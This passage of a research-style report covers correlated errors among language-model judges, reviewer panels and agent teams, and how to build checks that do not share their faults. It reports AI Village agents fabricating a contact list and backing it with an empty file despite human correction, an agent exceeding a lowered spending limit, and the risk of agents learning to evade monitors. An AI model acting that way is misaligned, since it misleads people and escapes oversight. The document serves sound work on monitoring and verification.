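On those 179 clearer items, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.30 instead of 0.39. Kohli also grouped items by how much people disagreed and shuffled each judge's errors within the groups, which removes all correlation except that due to human disagreement. The remaining correlation was only 0.06. In the simulations, human disagreement explained 6.8% of the gap between the real and independent panels, or 13.5% with finer groups.

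Those percentages describe difficulty for people. A sentence pair that people find easy could still be hard for every language model, just as some inputs were hard for most of the programmers in the experiments on separately written software. Kohli's prompt also named the three labels without defining them. On the items that all nine judges got wrong, 51% of the wrong verdicts were "contradiction" where people had chosen another label. The judges may have shared a stricter idea of the word than the annotators. That difference would still matter to a company that wanted the annotators' meaning.

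Agreement seems to be more trustworthy when the task is clearer. In the audit for *SynthAVE*, an expert checked 100 labels on which all 21 judges agreed and overturned none. Kohli's unanimous panels, by contrast, were wrong about 9% of the time. Finding no errors in 100 labels is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. The audit also covered only labels that the generating program supported, so the judges' agreement was not the only evidence for them.

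Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because errors also correlate on tasks with definite answers. In Chen's data, the average correlation between models was 0.53 on competition mathematics and 0.27 on programming problems, both graded by programs.

### When every model fails

An example shows how much the correlations between pairs leave open about an entire group. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and every pair is wrong together on 8. The correlation for each pair is 0.25 and the panel is worth two effective votes, but the errors can still fall in very different ways:

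| Questions | Shared errors coincide | Shared errors fall in separate pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Exactly two wrong | 0 | 24 |
| Exactly one wrong | 36 | 12 |
| None wrong | 56 | 64 |
| Majority right | 92 | 76 |
| At least one model right | 92 | 100 |

In the first arrangement, a majority vote is much better than a single model, but no method of choosing among the models' answers can correct the 8 questions that all three get wrong. In the second, at least one model is right on every question, but a majority vote does worse than any single model. Error rates and correlations alone are not enough to tell the two arrangements apart.

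Chen uses β for the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A majority vote, a router (which sends each question to the model most likely to answer it well) and a cascade (which tries a cheap model first) all end up delivering one of the models' own answers. Their accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β. The most that such a method can add to the best single model is

(share the best model gets wrong) − β

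Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The best model was right on 83.6% of 330 problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of them, so β, the share that every model failed, was 5.2%. The ceiling was therefore 94.8%, which is 11.2 points above the best model. On 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on five, so the ceiling was 92.1%, while the best model scored 82.5%.

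The models share so few failures on MATH-500 that the 95% interval for β runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a few mistakes in the answer key would noticeably change the result. Grading programs can also introduce errors. An early version of Chen's scored one model 26 points too low, and Chen had to regrade every answer.

Chen also used a standard statistical model to try to predict β from the correlations between pairs of language models. The statistical model predicted 2.1%, or 2.3% when it used each pair's own correlation. The true figure was about 2.5 times the first prediction (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). The prediction was exact for pairs of language models and got worse as the group grew.

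A common-mode failure would produce this pattern. Suppose a share π of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each of m models fails independently with probability a. Then

β = π + (1 − π) · aᵐ

If π is 5% and a is 20%, β is 8.8% for two models and 5.03% for five, already close to its floor of 5%. The standard model's prediction instead falls toward zero as the group grows.

The format of a question also matters. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. With that many models, at least one will often guess correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on the same 10 (12.7%). A panel of five language models graded the free-text answers, so shared grading mistakes might account for some of the 10. Still, an agent's work is usually more like writing a free-text answer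 than choosing among four options, so a low β on a multiple-choice test is poor evidence that at least one model in a team will get the real task right.

Even where the possible gain from combining models is large, it is hard to achieve. Chen built four routers for the pool of 15 models. The best captured about 9% of the possible gain, and the uncertainty range included zero. GPT-5-mini, used as a router and given a description of each model's strengths, always chose the model that was best overall. Similarly, at least one judge in Kohli's panel was right on 94.9% of the items, but the majority was right on far fewer.

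For a panel that approves or rejects work, the ceiling means that if all the reviewers approve a bad change, no way of counting their votes will stop it. A rule that lets any single reviewer block a release would catch every other bad change, but it would also raise more false alarms. The ceiling doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer from several drafts, or to one that runs a test and uses the result.

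Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants probably didn't suit the job, which had the same description at every firm. But when one model wrongly rejected an applicant, the other firms were less likely to interview that person than if they had decided independently.

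### Predicting which models will fail together

Measuring shared errors directly takes tasks with known answers, which many companies don't have. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict them from ordinary text. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' responses compressed together. If C is the compressed length of a text, the distance between responses x and y is

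[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

For example, if two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. Shared phrases and structure make the distance smaller. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance they could predict from byte-shuffled copies of the same responses. The remaining distance depends on the order of the characters, not on the length of the text or its mix of characters.

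On all ten benchmarks tested, models farther apart on this measure gave the same wrong answers less often. The average correlation was −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and for differences in the meaning of the responses. It shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 with better measures of meaning. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted shared wrong answers, so two models that phrase an idea differently or express different opinions in conversation may still make the same mistakes.

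The practical gain was modest. Tieman and Markou compared groups of five models chosen for high diversity on this measure with other groups of similar accuracy. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct ones per 100 questions, while the other groups gave 12.7 and 71.6. The remaining questions had no majority. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups differed mainly in answering fewer questions.

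The method looks only at text, so it can't directly observe the "generative process" named in the title. The measure could reflect a model's training, settings or instructions, and its link to shared errors was weaker with some other compression programs. Tieman and Markou leave tool-using agents for later work. For now, the method seems useful for narrowing the candidates for a panel when there are no labeled examples, but it can't show that the chosen models are independent.

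### Judges that don't write text

A judge with a different design might have different blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation, with three fast, inexpensive chat models. The decision models were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and the chat models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judged the same material, which included essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies.

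The decision models were often about as accurate as the chat models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much, but the two kinds of model made largely the same mistakes. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the chat models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The more expensive models from the same three companies also made these errors.

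This limits how much combining the two kinds of judge can improve accuracy. In a cascade, the decision model keeps the verdicts it is confident about and passes the others to a chat model. Cascades saved money, but even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold with hindsight, the best cascade was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

The overlap may look larger than it is. If a human label is wrong, good judges will confidently disagree with it, so an analysis of confident errors is likely to pick up bad labels. Rounding could also inflate the overlap, because Rao and Callison-Burch averaged the human ratings and rounded halves up, which affected 46.8% of the labels for the essays. On six of the seven sets with graded ratings, Jev and all three chat models gave lower average ratings than people did. Rounding could produce this pattern, but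 so could a shared difference in rating habits.

The two designs are also more similar than they sound, at least for the Decider, which Perplexity made by further training a Qwen model. Removing the written explanation changes the form of a judge's verdict, but much of the information it uses still comes from the original model. Rao and Callison-Burch ran these tests in September and October 2026, so the overlap in errors is not limited to the older models in Kohli's panel.

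## Building a check that does not share the agents' faults

Running a tester on another company's model removes only one shared cause of faults. The tester will still install version 2 if it reads the same plan as the agents. Before adding a check, the release team's engineers can list what it shares with the agents it monitors, separate what they can, and then test each separation by breaking something on purpose.

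| What the check may share | How to separate it | How to test the separation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Use a model from another family, or a program that contains no model | Run the check and the agents on cases with known answers, and count how often they are wrong together |
| Prompt and context | Write the check's instructions from the original request, and withhold the agents' messages | Add a false message to the agents' conversation and see whether the verdict changes |
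| Evidence | Have the check fetch its facts from a different original source | Put a plausible wrong value in the agents' source |
| Tools | Use a different parser, test program or search service | Make the agents' tool return a plausible wrong result |
| Hosting and credentials | Run the check on its own machine and account | Shut down the agents' machine and revoke their credentials, then see whether the check still reports |
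| Operator and incentives | Give the decision to someone whose targets don't depend on the release date | Slip known-bad changes into the queue on a busy day and count the approvals |

Engineers need cases with known answers to test whether two models are independent, because agreement alone doesn't show it. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that two models may agree because they reason independently, because both saw the test questions in training, or because they inherited the same habits. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) compares model judges' verdicts with the results of real A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as they agreed with the test results.

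Engineers should also test a panel with the context its members will share in use. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six open-weight models voted on whether items were unsafe. When all six first read a peer's message giving the wrong label, the panel flagged every harmless item, compared with 43% when the peer was silent. The models were poor reviewers even without the message, but no one could have predicted the 100% rate from their individual scores.

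The planted faults have to be believable. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model adopts another source's error more often when the error matches an answer the model already finds likely. A realistic test would change the library version to 2 rather than 900, which would be too easy to catch.

Human reviewers need testing too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends adding known errors to the approval queue and comparing what reviewers catch under a normal workload with what they catch when they have enough time. It also advises keeping a monitor's scores out of the agents' training, because training on them could teach the agents to evade the monitor.

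### Counting the faults behind an approval

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a way to count how many separate things must go wrong before a group of reviewers can approve a bad action. The method starts with a list of root faults, such as a stale database or a broken tool. The reviewers that one root fault can affect form an "epistemic fault domain". Each reviewer also has its own root fault, since it can make a mistake without any outside cause.

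He and Yu then define κ as the smallest number of root faults that together reach enough reviewers to approve the action. (The agreement measures in earlier sections use the same letter but are unrelated.)

Suppose five reviewers vote on a release and three approvals are enough. Three of them read the library version from the same stale data source, and the other two each have their own source. The stale source alone reaches three reviewers, so κ = 1. If all five had separate sources, it would take three faults to reach three reviewers, so κ would be 3. In general, if m approvals are enough and no fault reaches more than r reviewers, κ is at least m/r, rounded up, and at most m.

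If the engineers add four reviewers with separate sources but still require only three approvals, the three reviewers with the stale source can still approve the release by themselves, so κ stays at 1. In any group, faults that could produce enough approvals before new voters joined can still produce them afterward, so adding voters at a fixed threshold never raises κ. It can lower κ if a new voter uses a source that others already rely on.

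Raising the threshold can help. If four of the original five reviewers must approve, the stale source can cause a wrong approval only together with one more fault, so κ is 2. However, more good releases will fall short of the required votes. The engineers could instead keep the threshold at three and give two of the three affected reviewers their own sources, which raises κ to 3.

The count is only as accurate as the list of faults. Two services may look separate even though both read the same database, and discovering such a link can only lower κ. He and Yu therefore treat any source of unknown origin as shared. Their controller also recalculates κ after the vote, using records of what each reviewer actually read, and refuses the action if κ is too low, though false records would defeat this safeguard.

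An action can still be unsafe when κ is high, because several reviewers can make separate mistakes or the situation can change between the vote and the action. When κ is low, one fault could be enough to cause a failure if the reviewers it reaches are misled by it.

### Different models or different evidence

He and Yu simulated groups of three reviewers voting on unsafe actions while one fault was active. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that each group approved.

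| Reviewers | Two approvals needed | Three approvals needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, one source | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three models, one source | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, three sources | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three models, three sources | 6.7% | 0.1% |

Changing only the reviewers' models made almost no difference, while giving them separate evidence cut unsafe approvals to 6.7%. But He and Yu programmed the faults and used no real language models. Each reviewer exposed to a fault failed with a preset probability, and the comparison left out faults that copies of one model would share. The simulation therefore tests whether the logic works as intended, but it can't show how much different models would help in practice.

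Like Eckhardt and Lee's model, the simulation illustrates that voting can make results worse. With a faulty source, a single simulated reviewer approved 96.2% of unsafe actions, and a majority vote of seven reviewers using the same source approved all of them.

Real reviewers might notice that a stale figure looks odd. To test this, He and Yu wrote 120 tasks, but they leave running them to later work. In one task, an agent proposes deleting a copy of a database. A usage monitor wrongly shows no activity, while network records and the database's own status show active queries.

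The closest evidence from real models comes from an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, where an independent source reduced unsafe approvals much more than a different model did. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The agents ran on different models, but all their evidence came from o3's invented list.

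### Running the work and consulting outside records

Checking an answer by running a program gives evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. *DIANOIA* (2026) separates tasks by how much such a check can establish. A complete check settles whether an answer is right, as when a set of tests defines a short programming problem. A partial check removes some of the uncertainty, and many open-ended tasks have no outside check. The paper's mathematical guarantees are exact only when the check is complete and always gives the same result.

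Tests of real software are rarely complete. An exact checker misses whatever its specification leaves out and any differences between the test conditions and real use. For example, the release team's tests ran correctly, but on the wrong version of the library.

Asking another model to look for faults is a weaker substitute. In *VeriHarness* (2026), a challenger model examined claims on which ten attempts at a long task all agreed. Some of those claims were wrong, and the challenger upheld them.

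Outside records can be wrong too. The production package list might come from the same old inventory as the planner's note. The release team could compare the list with a second source, such as the version number that the running server reports. A difference would show an error, but a match is weak evidence if both numbers come from the same database.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, worked out when two anchors can also reveal how much of the judges' shared error they contain. In this model, a judge's score is the true quality, plus an error common to all judges, plus an error of its own. An anchor's score is the true quality, plus some multiple of the common error, plus an error of its own. The calculation uses covariances, which measure how strongly two sets of scores vary together:

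- K, between two judges
- M₁ and M₂, between the judges' average and each anchor
- P, between the two anchors

The variance of the true quality is then

(KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

For example, if K = 1.8, M₁ = 1.2, M₂ = 1.4 and P = 1.1, the result is 0.3/0.3, or 1. Subtracting this from K gives 0.8 for the variance of the common error. Subtracting it from M₁ and M₂ gives 0.2 and 0.4 for the anchors' covariances with that error. Both anchors therefore share some of the judges' error, the second more than the first. Afrin and Shihab proved that this cannot be determined from the judges' scores alone.

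The method isn't ready for practical use. Its assumptions failed on both real panels that Sunkavalli tested, a panel of three people rating stories and a panel of six language models. Applied to the language models anyway, it estimated correlations of 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03 between the anchors' errors and the judges' common error, although Sunkavalli had built the anchors to have correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The estimate of 1.03 is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1. A prompt template that all the judges share affects them in the same way, so no test within the panel can detect its effect.

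One of Sunkavalli's simulations shows the risk of trusting a single anchor. A standard method treated one anchor as clean, but that anchor's errors had a correlation of 0.6 with the judges' common error. The method then classified a second anchor as clean, although its true correlation was 0.5.

### Alarms that need no answer key

Suppose two judges each mark the same ten answers as right or wrong, and they disagree on six. Exactly one of them is mistaken on each of the six, so at least one judge made three or more mistakes. We can therefore tell that they aren't both 80% accurate on these ten without knowing the correct answers.

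*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to tests with more than two possible verdicts. A program checks, for every possible makeup of the answer key, whether both judges could meet a required accuracy. It raises an alarm only if no makeup allows this, so there are no false alarms.

In the paper's example, GPT-4 and a group of people each judged 25 pairs of chatbot replies, deciding whether reply A was better, reply B was better or the two were tied. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that they could not both have been right more than half the time on every kind of verdict. The published counts don't support this. If the correct answers were 7 for A, 13 for B and 5 ties, GPT-4 could have been right on 5, 10 and 5 of them respectively, and the people on 4, 13 and 3. Those are all more than half, so the method should not have raised an alarm.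 Its logic still holds, but this example doesn't show that it catches bad judges in practice.

The alarm can't show which judge is at fault, and it doesn't go off when all the judges make the same mistake. It would have missed the release team's error, since every agent accepted version 2.

A related test can catch some shared mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim as well. The test catches those 6 errors but misses the other 4, because accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one looks just like a correct answer.

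Models that tend to answer yes often contradict themselves, which makes the test look more sensitive than it is. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for this tendency, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. The test also needs pairs in which exactly one claim is true, and someone has to write them. Reviewers who had read the release team's plan would probably give consistent but wrong answers, accepting "production runs version 2" and rejecting "production runs version 3".

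### Reading a model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while producing its output. They sometimes contain information about a claim's truth that the model's answer doesn't reflect. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to label claims as true or false. They tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters on five datasets.

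On average, two models' ordinary answers both accepted 13.3% of false claims, while two probes both accepted 9.1%. Each figure has two parts, the overlap that independent errors would produce and the extra overlap due to correlation:

| | Expected from independent errors | Added by correlation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models' answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

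Nearly all the improvement came from the probes making fewer mistakes. Their errors were no less correlated than those in the models' answers (0.28 against 0.25). The comparison also favors the probes, because they were trained on labeled claims and the models were not.

Pairing models from different families had a similarly small effect. It reduced the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

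Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that both probes accepted. On the dataset it was trained on, the detector ranked a shared error as more suspicious than a correct agreement 82% of the time (guessing would give 50%). On new datasets the figure was about 64%, and for some pairs of models the detector did worse than guessing. It did no better with both models' activations than with one model's, and probes trained only to recognize true claims were better at finding shared errors. A company that wants such a check may therefore do best to build one accurate probe and test it on its own kind of work.

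Many companies use models through a provider that doesn't give access to activations. Even with access, a probe can find only information the model has. Probing the tester's activations would not reveal which library version the production servers run if the tester has never had that information.

### Deciding which cases to check

Outside checks take more resources than another vote, so a team has to choose where to use them. Repeating a simpler review can be worthless. Suppose a label has an 80% chance of being right, and reviewers with a shared bias approve 90% of labels whether they are right or wrong. After three approvals, the chance is still 80%. A calculation that treated the reviewers as independent, and assumed they approve 90% of right labels but only 30% of wrong ones, would give 99%.

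Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that such a system can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Their method tracks both explanations, a correct label and a shared bias. When more reviews can't distinguish between them, it can request a fresh label or send the case to an arbiter. In a test on a fact-checking dataset, the method made no labeling errors and cost 17% less than a version that planned only one step ahead, but only 2.7% less than a version that estimated correctness and bias separately. Most of the practical value may therefore come from knowing when to stop repeating a review.

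Another common approach is to check the cases on which reviewers disagree. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, used a mathematical model to find out when this works. Nine agents vote yes or no, and each is normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, a shared failure such as a bad source makes each agent wrong much more often. The model implies the following chances that the majority is wrong:

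| Vote | Agents wrong 80% of the time in a shared failure | Agents wrong 90% of the time in a shared failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 4 | 26% | 21% |
| 6 to 3 | 11% | 4% |
| 7 to 2 | 10% | 6% |
| 8 to 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 9 to 0 | 10% | 24% |

Close votes are the riskiest under the milder failure, but unanimous votes are the riskiest under the more severe one, because nine agents that have all read the same bad source usually agree. Out of 1,000 cases, about 121 end in a unanimous correct vote and 39 in a unanimous wrong one.

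Krishnamaneni and Kurni compared three ways of choosing which cases to send to a verifier that is wrong 2% of the time. Each selected the same share of cases, about a quarter.

| Cases checked | Final error, milder failure | Final error, more severe failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| Close votes | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Random | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Those where a check helps most | 7.9% | 6.7% |

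When the shared failure is severe, checking close votes is worse than checking votes chosen at random. The best plan in that case is to check unanimous votes first and 5-to-4 votes next.

The verifier must not share the agents' failure. If it is always wrong when the milder failure occurs, checking every case raises the error rate slightly, from 11.6% to 11.8%. All these figures come from a model in which the agents are equally skilled and their mistakes are otherwise independent, so the exact point at which unanimous votes become riskier will differ in practice.

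A real team doesn't know in advance how severe its shared failures are. It can find out by sending some cases from every vote split, including unanimous ones, to a check that uses separate evidence, and recording how often the majority was wrong. The team needs the full vote counts for this because group majorities can hide the actual split. If three groups of three agents each report only their majority, a proposal with two yes votes in each of two groups and none in the third appears to win, although only four of the nine agents supported it.

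In the faulty release, nobody disagreed. A rule that sends only disputed changes to an outside check would have let it through.

### Checks that cross company lines

Suppose the billing company hires a mailing firm whose agent sends the reminders. The billing company can't inspect that agent's model, prompt or data, and the mailing firm can't inspect the release team. Each may test its own part thoroughly while nobody tests the two together. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap. They also describe a monitoring gap, in which each company can watch its own agents but not the wider pattern they are part of.

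What the companies can do depends on the rules they share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings:

- One organization governs every agent. It can assemble the whole system in a sandbox and add faults, such as delayed replies or contradictory tool results.
- Several organizations accept common rules. They can agree to test their agents together in a shared environment and to report incidents to one another.
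- Agents meet on the open internet with no common rules. A company should then assume that any unfamiliar agent may be hostile, and limit what its own agent can do.

If the mailing firm refuses a joint test, the billing company can build stand-ins for the firm's agent. Tests with stand-ins give weaker evidence, because the stand-ins reflect the billing company's guesses about that agent. They may also run on the same model as the release team and share its mistakes.

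Investigating a failure also requires records from both organizations. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organization cryptographically sign a log of its own agents' actions, and that the shared log reveal any later changes. A signature proves that the mailing firm vouched for its record, but the record could still be false. For important decisions, the billing company would want a source of evidence outside the firm's log, such as test customers whose mailboxes the billing company controls.

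Some checks have to happen at the moment of action. In an example from the framework, a buyer authorizes an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Asking the buyer to confirm before the purchase would have prevented this. A waiting period before the deal takes effect would have given the buyer time to cancel.

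The framework describes possible controls but does not measure how well they work across organizations. It describes joint testing as an open problem, partly because different vendors' systems may not work together and partly because agents change their behavior as they adapt to one another. In the meantime, He and Yu's rule for unknown sources is a cautious way to proceed. Until the mailing firm discloses where its agent gets its facts, the billing company should treat that agent's approval as based on the same evidence as its own agent's.

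## What separation costs in coordination

If the tester had not seen the plan's technical notes, it would not have received the wrong version number, but it would also have missed any correct notes. Dividing work among agents also takes extra messages and time. On some tasks these drawbacks outweigh the benefit, and a single agent does better than any team.

### One agent against four kinds of team

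Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, most of them with three working agents. (This is a different Kim from the one whose group studied correlated errors.)

- Isolated agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs.
- Peers debate their answers over several rounds.
- Orchestrated agents form a star around an orchestrator.
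- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator, but the agents can also message one another.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, system and benchmark. Every system used the same tools and prompts. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the percentage by which two of the teams' rates were above or below it.

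| Task | Single agent | Isolated agents | Orchestrated agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

On financial analysis, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The agents could work in parallel, with one reading company filings while others looked at news and operations. The Minecraft tasks, however, have to be done step by step. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the item. The team assigned the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although everyone could already see the inventory and only the crafting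 was necessary.

Kim and colleagues describe the systems as matched for compute, but the teams probably used more. Orchestrated teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. According to the paper's appendix, a single agent got 10 iterations and an orchestrated team got up to 45. Extra compute would make the teams' gains less impressive and their losses more striking.

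The newest models in the main experiment date from 2025, and the tests on software bugs and command-line tasks used only 20 tasks per combination. The exact percentages are therefore less useful than the contrast between work that divides naturally and work that doesn't.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that extra agents help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt when it succeeds more often. The benchmarks only partly fit this rule. With office tools, peer agents did slightly better than the single agent's 63%. On command-line tasks, where the single agent managed only 34%, an orchestrator made results worse.

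The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weak. The threshold is the ratio of two estimated effects. The first, the effect of the number of agents, is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). The second, which describes how the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent improves, is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The full statistical model correctly predicted the best system for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but on web research with three newer language models, it wrongly predicted the hybrid each time.

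Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, using simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that worked with the database, and an adviser on company policy. Across the 12 combinations of model and company in the main analysis, the team's success rate averaged 28 percentage points below a single agent's (95% interval 12 to 44).

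In the two combinations where the 45% rule predicts a benefit, the team did 13 and 22 points worse than the single agent. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. It also made no measurable difference to the number of wrongful database changes, and reducing those was the main reason to expect a team to help.

The result partly reflects one badly placed boundary in the team's design. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, although an agent that orders a change needs to know what the tool will accept. The database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's change orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. In one combination, using a different model to play the customer also turned a tie into a 10-point advantage for the team.

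*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that require linking several facts. With equal reasoning budgets, single agents matched or beat five kinds of team unless something impaired their use of the context. A team may therefore be worth using when one agent would have too much to read. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that dividing work among agents is easiest to justify when they really differ in permissions, models, owners or verifiable expertise.

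### Overhead and the 17.2 figure

Kim and colleagues measured coordination overhead in turns. A turn is one round of reasoning and response, so an overhead of 285% means a team took 285% more turns than a single agent. The error ratios below follow from the success rates, and the last column gives the study's often-quoted "error amplification" figures.

| System | Turns per task | Overhead | Success rate | Error rate relative to a single agent | Error amplification |
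| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Isolated agents | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrated agents | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Isolated agents exchange no messages, so their 58% overhead is probably duplicated work. Some turns can run in parallel, so overhead doesn't translate directly into waiting time. Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to averages for systems of one to four agents. It predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, but both numbers are extrapolations.

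Kim and colleagues put the actual ratio of task error rates at about 1.1 to 1.3, so the 17.2 figure does not mean that isolated agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1.87. The averages in the table give slightly lower values than 1.1 to 1.3, apparently because they cover only the first four benchmarks, but including the other two changes little (about 1.14 for isolated agents and 1.03 for orchestrated ones).

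The 17.2 comes from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' logs. Kim and colleagues define it as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents. The high value for isolated agents is hard to interpret, because those agents don't coordinate and the paper's count of error types includes no coordination failures for them.

Amplification did not predict performance by itself either (p = 0.658), although its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant. The analysis uses one amplification value for each of the five kinds of system across all benchmarks. With only these five values, no analysis can separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between the systems.

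The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of communication from the effect of checking, because the isolated agents had neither. The system joined their outputs end to end without comparing them or taking a vote, while an orchestrator could inspect its agents' work before combining it. None of the five systems kept agents apart and then checked their outputs, which is the design the release team needs, so the 17.2 and 4.4 figures are not evidence against it.

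An orchestrator did seem to reduce one kind of mistake, overlooking information established earlier. The rate was 24.1% for isolated agents and 8.3% for orchestrated ones. Isolation plausibly contributes to this mistake, since an agent can't use a fact it hasn't been given.

### A theorem about error amplification

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives limits on amplification and compares them with these figures. Suppose n agents each do one part of a job, each part is wrong with probability p, and the job fails if any part is wrong. If the errors are independent, the job fails with probability

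1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

Amplification is the failure rate of the combined work divided by p, the failure rate of one agent on one part. With n agents, it is at most n. If a hub catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d). In Banu's example, three coders each have a 10% error rate. Without a reviewer, the combined change is wrong 27.1% of the time, an amplification of 2.71. With a reviewer as the hub, catching half of the errors, it is wrong 14.3% of the time, an amplification of 1.43.

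The mathematics is correct, but the published figures don't support it. With three agents, amplification can't exceed 3, far below the published 17.2. Banu worked from the earlier version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which covered four benchmarks, and treats 17.2 and 4.4 as ratios of task error rates. Banu warns against inserting them into the formulas and claims only that they fall in the predicted order. Since the figures measure something else, the matching order is weak evidence.

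The theorem also compares a team that does three parts with an agent that does one. A single agent that did all three parts, with the same 10% error rate on each, would also fail 27.1% of the time. The amplification in this model therefore comes from the amount of work, not from dividing it. The reduction comes from checking the finished parts, and the proof doesn't require the coders to exchange anything.

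Banu's invented examples of handoffs are more useful for deciding whether to split a job. Suppose fixing a bug takes three steps of 100 tokens each. If three agents do one step each, there are two handoffs. Each handoff takes 25 tokens to pass on the message and 20 to reconstruct what it leaves out, so the total rises from 300 tokens to 390. But if three separate reviews take 8 minutes each and coordination takes 2, three agents working in parallel finish in 10 minutes, while one agent would take 24.

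### What agents miss when their state is private

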